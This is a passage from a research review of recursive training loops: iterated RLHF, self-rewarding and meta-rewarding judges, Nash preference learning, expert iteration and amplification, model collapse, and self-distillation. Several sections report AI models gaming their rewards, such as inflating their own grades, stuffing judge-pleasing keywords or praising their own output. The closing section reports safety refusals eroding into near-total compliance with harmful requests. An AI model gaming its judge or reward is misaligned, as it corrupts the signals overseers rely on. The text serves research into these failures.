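Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how the loop can still fail. The policy produces the answers on which the reward model retrains, so it influences its own future rewards. They prove that a policy that took this influence into account would maximise

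r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here r is the learned reward, I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when answer y gets more weight in training, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward. If labels are accurate, the second term lowers the value of overrated answers, because retraining would correct their scores.

Standard training leaves this term out. The policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce them. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In a test with a small Llama model, they prevented it by adding a penalty based on the missing term.

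In their small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. Suppose people like answers of medium length, but the reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Correct labels on short answers teach it that longer is better, and correct labels on long answers teach it the opposite. The policy could then swing back and forth past the right length. Pooling comparisons from every round, as Wolf and colleagues did, probably helps by giving the current policy less influence over the reward model.

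### Models that judge their own answers

Some loops have no outside judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned only on human-written answers and human-ranked examples of judging. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the new model judged the next round.

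| Round | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model got better at both answering and judging, but most of the improvement in judging came from the human-ranked examples, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-judging then added only three points. GPT-4 judged which answers won and may have favoured longer ones, although Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. They expected the improvement to level off with more rounds.

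*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role to improve the judging. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered prompts, scored the answers and then, as a meta-judge, compared pairs of its own judgements. To stop answers from growing longer, the method chose the shortest answer when several had nearly equal top scores. After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the meta-judge.

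The judge soon became too generous because the meta-judge it learned from favoured higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score for a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The training signal had drifted, and with most scores near the maximum, it also separated good answers from bad ones less well. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

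The model's agreement with GPT-4 on a fixed set of answer pairs rose from 56.0% before training to 57.4% at the end. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last. Its answers kept getting better after its judging had largely stopped improving.

Inflated scores do limited damage in these two loops because training uses only the ranking of the answers. Adding half a point to every score doesn't change the ranking unless some scores reach the maximum. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used a model's grade for its own answer directly as the reward, which removed this protection. Training reinforced the grade along with the answer, so the model could increase its reward just by grading itself higher.

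When Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded according to its own grades on a summarisation task, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grades did not affect its reward, they exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they did. Separating grades from rewards therefore reduced the inflation but did not make the model well calibrated. Inflation was much lower on tasks with clear answers, such as classifying film reviews.

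Self-judging is more promising where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used it to train a model on number puzzles and integration problems and reported an 8% improvement, in line with formal verification. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent earned a small reward for judging its own steps and a larger external reward for completing the task. The accuracy of these self-judgements, as assessed by an outside judge, GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps.

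A separate judge can also be exploited. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The program found that certain keywords raised the scores and put a preamble full of them before every explanation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar tactic, in which a model praises its own output. Its developers base part of the reward on fixed rules, which praise cannot affect.

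*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 pairings of judge and policy and found that policies exploited more accurate judges less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

Self-judging also has theoretical support. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, repeated rounds can recover from a poor starting model that a single round would probably fail to fix, because the process converges to a stable point. However, that point may not be the one the designers wanted.

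### Do judges prefer their own writing?

If a judge favours its own answers, it could pass its quirks on to later generations. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality.

Recent results disagree on how common self-preference bias is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no clear bias. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, found only a small effect after controlling for quality, mostly in the judge from Google. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or model family more than human labellers did.

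A preference for familiar text, one proposed explanation for judges' self-preference bias, may not fully account for it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted on a coding benchmark even among the texts the judge found most predictable. The bias also grew with answer length.

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, one model writes all the candidate answers, so an equal bonus for all of them would not change their ranking. Self-preference matters more when a judge compares its own model's answers with those of people or other models.

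### Three raters and no best answer

So far, the judges have been imperfect estimates of some true ranking of answers. But there may be no such ranking. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C. Each has a consistent order, yet the majority does not:

| Choice | Rater 1 (A, B, C) | Rater 2 (B, C, A) | Rater 3 (C, A, B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
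| C or A | A | C | C | C |

A reward model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, because it cannot score A above B, B above C and C above A. If each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority and each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

In iterated training, the fit also depends on which answers the policy currently writes. If it writes mostly A and C, most comparisons favour C, and the policy moves towards C. Once it writes mostly C and B, it moves towards B, and then back to A. Pooling comparisons from all rounds should dampen this cycle, much as fictitious play does by responding to the opponent's average past play.

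### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and treats preference as a game between two policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal as

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of [P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref)]

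The policy π maximizes its win rate against its worst-case opponent π′. Each policy's objective includes a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example with three raters, this policy gives each answer a third of the time.

Naive self-play can cycle here, as in rock-paper-scissors, because a policy that mostly answers A does better by shifting to C, then to B, then back to A. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that using the average of these policies instead is impractical, because it would require storing and running every past language model.

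The KL term works against the cycle by pulling every update towards the same reference. Against a fixed opponent, the best response is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π′)/β)

If the reference gives A, B and C equal probability and the opponent always answers A, the best response without a penalty is to answer C every time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best response is to answer C 82% of the time, and with β = 1, only 39%. The penalty makes the policy respond less sharply, so it is less likely to overshoot.

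The pull toward the reference also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the reference answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C, and an opponent that always answers C would win 59% of comparisons against it. Like AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play, this pull makes learning more stable but changes what training rewards.

Other methods stabilise the latest policy. Zhou and colleagues take a trial step, see which answers would beat the resulting policy, and use this to update the original policy. Tiapkin and colleagues found that simple self-play may become unstable if the KL penalty is too weak. They add a running average of recent policies as a second anchor, which slows each update, while the fixed reference limits how far the policy can move overall.

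Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one method's latest policy converges without regularisation towards a reference, after an initial period that can include oscillation. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. A, B and C meet this condition, but a language model is unlikely to, because most of the texts it could write are bad answers to any given question.

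All these methods also depend on which answers they compare. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a standard method, which samples only from its current policy, almost never sees the answers that would expose its weakness. The number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to e^(1/(4β)), which is about 12 when β is 0.1 and about 72 billion when β is 0.01. This is a worst case, but KataGo's blind spots had a similar cause, since self-play rarely reached the positions that revealed them.

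### Cycles in model judges

A single model judge can also have cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo on groups of three models in four scenarios with different quality gaps between the models. It found cycles in all four, generally more often when the models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles more often, at about the same rate whatever the gap. Xu and colleagues tried six prompts, but *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvement as limited.

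These cycles may have a different cause from those among the three raters. The raters disagree about what is good, and an equilibrium that mixes A, B and C is a reasonable compromise. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably produced cycles because it couldn't tell the answers apart and fell back on biases. Nash learning with such a judge would find an equilibrium that reflects those biases, so a better judge would help more than a better algorithm.

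### What repeated selection removes

Even when everyone's preferences are consistent and fixed, repeated selection can remove answers that many people like. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a loop with two selectors. In each round, the Owner (the developer) selects from the model's outputs, and the next model learns to reproduce the selection. The Public then selects from the new model's outputs, and its choices join the dataset for later rounds. Both selectors choose by the Bradley–Terry formula.

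Small preferences add up quickly in such a loop. Suppose a selector compares two outputs at a time, chooses A over B 75% of the time, and starts with equal numbers of each. If each new model copies the selected outputs, A's share is 62.5% after one round, 74% after two and 95% after five. B eventually disappears, even though it still wins a quarter of its comparisons with A.

If the Owner and the Public rank different outputs highest, Falahati and colleagues prove that no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

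- **Full coverage:** outputs that are best for only one of the two selectors keep some share in the long run, for both selectors.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the Owner's and the Public's preferences would not change the final result.
- **Independence from the start:** any two initial models that give every output some probability lead to the same result.

They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up, but their other theorems imply that full coverage is always lost. If the two selectors share some favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, the survivors are the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best. Giving up symmetry or independence would therefore not restore full coverage.

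The results rest on strong assumptions: two selectors have fixed preferences, each new model reproduces the selected outputs perfectly, and the original data shrinks to a negligible share. The theorem doesn't cover loops that keep adding human data or anchor the model to a fixed reference.

The Owner's advantage also depends on how the loop works. If each model instead trained only on outputs that both selectors had chosen from large pools, the outputs with the highest combined reward would dominate, and neither selector would have an advantage.

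The researchers also tested the theory with GPT-2, giving the Owner and the Public different preferences for sentence length. When those preferences did not overlap, sentences settled at around four words. It is unclear whether this supports the theorem, because the paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

The theorem also does not show that the Owner's objective drifts. In every case that Falahati and colleagues analyse, the surviving outputs are among the Owner's favourites, so the model's behaviour moves closer to what the Owner's reward favours. The process reduces variety and the Public's influence, which amounts to objective drift only if the designers also wanted to preserve them.

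## Repeated distillation: what is sharpened and what is lost

If the teacher in distillation is the previous generation, a student can at best copy it exactly, and the next student learns any flaws in the copy. A chain of students can improve only if something makes each teacher better than the previous student, as search does in board games.

### Search as the teacher

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this loop expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that runs 10,000 simulated games before each move. Each iteration has four steps:

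1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to reproduce those proportions.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves.

If the search tried move a in position s n(s, a) times out of n(s), the loss in step 3 is

L = −Σₐ [n(s, a)/n(s)] log π(a|s)

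which is smallest when the apprentice's probabilities π match the proportions. Anthony and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the expert's chosen move. The two networks predicted that move about equally well, but the one trained on proportions was about 50 Elo stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, this loss hardly penalises the network for preferring the other one.

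With more data, the apprentice roughly matched the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games. A search guided by the apprentice beat the unguided search 97% of the time, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of the time. Progress in each iteration depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns.

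AlphaZero runs this loop continuously and also learns to predict the result. Its loss is the Hex loss plus (z − v)², the squared gap between the real result z and the predicted result v. This term corrects errors that the search and the network would otherwise reinforce in each other. Suppose the network gives a losing position a value v of 0.6. The search then favours moves that lead to the position, and the network is trained to favour them too. When the games reach that position and are lost, z is −1 and the squared error is 2.56. Training lowers v, and the search begins to avoid the position. If the network learned v from the search's own estimates instead of from z, the error could persist. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training.

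The result of a game can correct errors only in positions that the games reach, which is why KataGo's blind spots survived. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies expert iteration to language models.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Most tasks have no rule that decides who won. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), a post that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first published in 2017, proposes a similar loop for such tasks. In the version known as iterated distillation and amplification, a person working with several copies of the current model takes the place of the search. In the amplification step, the person splits a question into parts, gives the parts to the copies and combines their answers. The distillation step then trains the next model to give the combined answer directly, and the person works with copies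 of that model in the next round.

If the first model imitates one person and each person hands out two subquestions, the model after five rounds represents the work of a tree of 63 people. OpenAI says this differs from expert iteration because it builds up a training signal instead of reinforcing an existing one. The objective exists only in how the person divides questions and combines answers.

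The proposal requires that the first model already has roughly the right aims, that people can divide hard tasks into manageable parts, and that amplification preserves the objective. Christiano accepts that tree search would not preserve the objective in the real world, because it would maximise whatever simple goal it had, but he suggests that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might preserve it.

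Distillation errors must also stay small, or someone must catch them. If each of the 63 pieces of work goes wrong 1% of the time, and the final answer is right only when all of them are, the final answer is right only 53% of the time. Asking three copies each subquestion and taking the majority answer would keep the final error rate near 1%, but only if the copies made independent mistakes, and copies of the same model often make the same ones.

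*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A fixed program replaced the person, splitting each question and combining the answers to its parts. The model that answered the parts started out guessing at random. It first learned to answer questions that needed no help, then harder ones that built on them.

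Christiano and colleagues' model learned all five tasks. It learned at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is evidence that such a training loop can be stable without an external score. However, the program that split the questions was always right and never changed, so the loop still had a fixed source of correct guidance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real tasks.

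### Objections to amplification

In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that in Go somebody eventually wins, which keeps the network tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the experiments.

A deeper objection is that a team of well-intentioned members may not be well-intentioned as a whole. If each person sees only a fragment of a plan, nobody may be able to notice that it is harmful. Christiano replies that harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures, so the task is to combine harmless parts without introducing such pressures. He concedes that the proposal fails if the team introduces them. The disagreement is largely about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces without running a process that none of them understands,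 and experiments could help settle it.

Another objection is that a copy that seems accurate to human inspectors may still have flaws they can't see. Christiano hopes that the amplified team, which should be more capable than the model it trains, can examine that model's internal workings, so that the approach doesn't rely on perfect copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team inspects the model whenever the target it is learning to imitate changes. This is meant to catch errors between generations, but nobody has shown that a team can reliably find them. Christiano has said that proving such oversight impossible would be close to fatal for the approach.

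Safety restrictions could also make the method too slow to compete. A commenter called Ofer guessed that there was a 5% chance a safe version would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted system, and a 30% chance it would take at most ten times as long. Christiano paid for good objections through a *Prize for probable problems*. The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in small pieces.

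### Copying a copy

Without a stronger teacher or an external check, even an unbiased learner gradually loses information. Take 100 samples from a normal distribution (the bell curve), fit a new normal distribution to them, then draw the next 100 samples from the fit. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance divides by the number of samples, n, which makes it slightly too small on average:

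E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₖ

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero. The average stays constant because a few chains with a large variance offset the many whose variance has shrunk. For example, if a variance of 1 rises or falls by half at each step with equal probability, its average stays at 1, but after two steps three of the four possible results are below 1. In the example with 100 samples, the variance of a typical chain falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations with the unbiased estimate, and to about 13% with the biased one.

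This process is slow when there is a lot of data. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Rare items disappear first. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

In this model, a word that disappears can never return. A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations, but one that occurs ten times is guaranteed only a 63% chance.

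### Keeping the original data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this problem widely known as model collapse. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later generation on text from the one before. They ran ten generations with no original data and ten with 10% of it preserved, using five random seeds for each. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses these runs, describes a sharp rise in perplexity on held-out human text within one generation, followed by a plateau. The size of the rise depended on whether the original data remained.

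In these runs, the training signal drifts. The first model learns to predict human text, while each later model mostly learns to predict its predecessor's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers are more likely to add synthetic text to their existing data than to replace it. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. A growing dataset made up only of synthetic stories still made successive models worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone did not explain the difference.

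They also analyse a chain of linear models, in which each generation adds new error to what it inherits. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount. If the data is all synthetic but the dataset grows, generation i adds 1/i as much as the first. If new data accumulates alongside the original data, generation i adds only 1/i² as much. After 100 generations, the totals are 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6 times the first generation's error. Only the last total has an upper limit, even though the original data makes up a shrinking share of the pool, down to 1% by generation 100.

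Accumulation therefore prevents runaway error, but not every loss. In a test with images of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept major features such as gender but no longer varied in details such as glasses. The story experiments measured fidelity to text written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so keeping the original data also preserves its faults. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports later findings that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

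### Drift through the data alone

A chain of models can drift because each model inherits its predecessor's weights, its predecessor's text, or both. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ruled out inherited weights. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation, so any cumulative drift had to pass through the text.

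The researchers drew on iterated learning, the study of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Human learners tend to make a language more regular, and the models did too. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%. By the third generation, "wrung" had become "wringed", while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the end. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than basic sentence patterns.

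Guo and colleagues also measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, a sign that a language combines its parts systematically. In one condition, a larger model scored the passages on tasks such as answering questions about them, and only the best 70% went into training.

| Generation | Systematic structure, no filter | Systematic structure, best 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 |
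| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Without the filter, structure first improved and then declined, so a developer who stopped after three generations would have seen only sharpening. Keeping a random 70% of passages was no better than no filter, with a final score of 0.33. Choosing passages that still communicated something did help. The scoring model stayed outside the loop and so acted as an imperfect external check. Even with this filter, irregular verb use fell by 15%, compared with 43% without it.

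### Reused random seeds

Suresh and colleagues' theory predicts slow loss, but some experiments found repeated phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces one kind of rapid collapse to the random numbers a program uses to choose words. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and reusing the seed reproduces the same sequence.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, draws a random number x for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to x. If the whole batch shares one seed, every text in it gets the same draws at the same step. A token with probability p then wins in a share of the texts given by

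w = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

averaged over the other tokens' draws. With p = 10% and a lucky draw of x = 0.05, the token appears in about 64% of the texts. Fine-tuning on them raises its probability, perhaps to 20%. If the next generation reuses the seed, the token gets the same lucky draw and wins 82% of the time. With a new draw, it would win 20% of the time on average.

Liu and Han tested this with four ways of setting seeds. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. All runs began at 98% or higher.

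| Seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the batch, same every generation | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Shared by the batch, new every generation | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Separate for each text, same every generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Separate for each text, new every generation | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Models collapsed rapidly only when the seed was both shared and reused. Seven models from five families fell to between 4.5% and 38% with a shared, repeated seed, but stayed at 98% or higher with independent seeds. The collapse also affected the weights. When one collapsed model generated text with separate seeds, its most common phrase still opened 46% of the samples.

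Independent seeds did not remove all drift. Five of the eight models changed slowly, with perplexity increases over three generations ranging from a third to about a doubling. The other three became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad and then loops of punctuation, while two Qwen models more gradually began producing word lists and switching languages. The count of unique sequences did not reveal this because the incoherent samples still differed from one another.

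Liu and Han also compared restarting from the base model with continuing from the previous generation's weights. For StableLM-2-1.6B with independent seeds, the two approaches gave about the same results through five generations. Together with Guo and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that much of the drift can pass between generations through text alone.

It is unclear how many earlier results depended on repeated seeds. Liu and Han found the same seed pattern in the code of one published study of model collapse. In one iteration of that study's released data, three-quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. They do not claim that this explains the study's conclusions, and they did not check other studies. Their own experiments used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and mostly one run per condition.

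### When losing variety matters

Narrowing is harmless when the discarded outputs are worse by the stated objective and later generations don't need them. AlphaZero's loss of weak opening moves is probably an example, since search and game results showed which moves to drop. But if the objective is to represent human language, losing rare constructions is objective drift in behaviour, even if every remaining sentence is fluent.

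For problem-solving, the same narrowing can help on some questions and hurt on others. In an invented example, a model answers each of 80 questions correctly 60% of the time. On each of 20 harder ones, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. If repeated distillation makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 80%, but it never answers the harder questions correctly. Before distillation, ten attempts at a harder question would have included the right answer 97% of the time, and an external check could have picked it out for the next generation to learn.

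Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that a model's answers can become less varied without becoming less accurate. Han trained masked diffusion models, which fill in several words at once, for four rounds on their own answers to school mathematics problems. With the usual method of choosing words, the answers of one model, LLaDA, became more alike and its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. When Han trained it only on correct answers, its answers became even more alike, but its accuracy rose slightly, to 65%.

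A correctness filter preserves only the behavior it checks. With a different way of choosing words, LLaDA began to mark the end of its answers too early, after 47 tokens on average instead of 199, and then kept writing. Filtering for correct answers made almost no difference, because the filter accepted a correct number even if it came after the end marker. The filtered model's score on the whole text rose from 13.5% to 21.7%, while its accuracy before the marker fell from 12.9% to 1.6%. The marker still moved when half the training data consisted of answers that the original model had written one token at a time.

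A behaviour that matters only in rare situations, such as refusing an unusual harmful request, could disappear in the same way without affecting the average score. Developers would need to test such cases separately, using the same prompts for every generation.

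## Safety behaviour under repeated self-training

Repeated self-training can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests without lowering its ordinary test scores. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained two language models on their own answers, which were safe at the start. After about a hundred updates, both models complied with nearly every harmful request in a standard test, but their scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall.

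### A teacher that gets an extra cue

In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. Both get the same prompt, but the teacher also gets a short extra text called a cue. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as if the cue were there. Developers use this to build the effect of an instruction or feedback into a model's weights. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update and gets the cue again.

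For a prompt x, a cue f and an answer y, the loss in one version is

L = Σₜ D(π_old(· | x, f, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

where D is the KL divergence, y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and π_old is the model as it was before the update. In this version the teacher writes the answer. In the other, the student writes it without the cue, and the teacher only supplies probabilities. Since π_old changes after every update, each update is in effect a new generation.

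Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The model wrote a new answer for every update. The cue was either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding either one to a prompt did not make the original models more compliant. The control cue was "Do not help with my request".

The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests that did not include the training prompts. Another model judged whether each answer complied. With "Excellent" and teacher-written answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. With student-written answers, it rose less, to between 47% and 57%, except that Qwen3 reached 73% with "I like Owls". Compliance fell or stayed about the same with the instruction not to help.

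The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user instructed to be friendly and accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64% when this user asked for clear explanations before each answer, and to as much as 55% when it praised each answer afterwards. The user praised whatever the model wrote, so it praised refusals at first and unsafe answers later.

### Why the moving teacher matters

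Two control experiments show that the rise in compliance depends on the updated model becoming the next teacher. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the original models on their 20 safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and compliance did not rise. The recursive loop uses the same loss formula in every round, but the teacher that supplies the target keeps changing, so the training signal drifts.

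In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening its answer with a compliant word, and the cue raises the odds of this by a tenth. If the teacher is frozen, the student's chance rises to about 0.11% and stays there. If each student becomes the next teacher, the cue raises the odds by another tenth every round, so the chance passes 50% after 73 rounds and reaches about 95% after 103.

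Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism. As training went on, the models moved away from the original mostly in the first few tokens of their answers, where earlier research also found much of the effect of safety training. An answer that doesn't open with a refusal is more likely to comply. But this is only a hypothesis, and the cues did not raise compliance in the original models, so the first shifts must have been too small, or of the wrong kind, to show up in that measure.

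Mixing in harmless prompts gave little protection. The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance after training with "Excellent" and teacher-written answers.

| Training prompts | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 15 harmful, 5 benign | 99% | 88% |
| 10 harmful, 10 benign | 94% | 84% |
| 5 harmful, 15 benign | 90% | 72% |

With student-written answers, however, the last mixture lowered Qwen3's compliance to 14%. Randomly chosen benign prompts alone did not make the models less safe, but certain benign prompts did, raising compliance to 70% for Phi-4 and 83% for Qwen3. A developer therefore can't rule out the problem just by checking that every prompt is harmless.

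Larger models shifted more. Among Qwen3 models trained with "Excellent", compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Larger models started out less compliant, so they had more room to get worse. The researchers also note that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which would increase the cue's effect.

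These figures show how bad the result can get rather than what a typical run would produce, because the researchers reported the checkpoint in each setting with the highest combined compliance and harmfulness scores on a validation set. They excluded any model that wrote nonsense in more than 5% of its answers. Models trained for long enough broke down into nonsense. Compliance scores also overstate the danger, because an answer can comply without being very useful. After training on the selected benign prompts, the models scored at most 24% on StrongREJECT, a test that grades how harmful each answer is.

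### Self-distillation that strengthens refusals

Much the same method can make a model safer when it uses a frozen teacher and a different cue. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. They gave it one instruction that encouraged it to refuse harmful requests and another that encouraged it to help with harmless ones. The student generated its answers without these instructions, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

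The instruction for harmful requests was chosen by measuring how often it turned the original model's unsafe answers into safe ones. In tests on three models, the instructions succeeded between 9% and 78% of the time, and a higher success rate always led to a safer student model.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a simpler method. A frozen copy of the model, given a similar instruction, writes refusals. A separate safety classifier removes any that are unsafe, and the model trains on the rest. Fu and colleagues compared both methods with SafeChain, which trains on answers from a larger model. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B.

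| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 0.8% | 84.0 |
| SafeChain | 34.0% | 0.8% | 84.3 |
| *ThinkSafe* | 1.1% | 8.1% | 83.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | 1.9% | 6.2% | 86.6 |

Training on a model's own answers therefore doesn't have to weaken its safety, and here it worked much better than training on another model's answers. The drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. Both methods also depend on the model already being able to refuse, and *ThinkSafe* may not work on a base model without earlier safety training.

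Neither study tested what happens when the student becomes the next teacher, and *ThinkSafe* leaves that question to future work. The nearest evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose control cue did not raise compliance even in a recursive loop. But choosing a cue by its effect on the original model may not be enough, since the cue "Excellent" also looked harmless by that measure.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

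Models often inherit habits that are visible in the text they train on from other models. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, the small Llama model that became more neutral on immigration had trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and GPT-3.5. The researchers think the model picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse or stay neutral. Training it on a different dataset hardly changed its probability of giving a neutral answer. Later preference training rarely altered stances acquired this way, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values.

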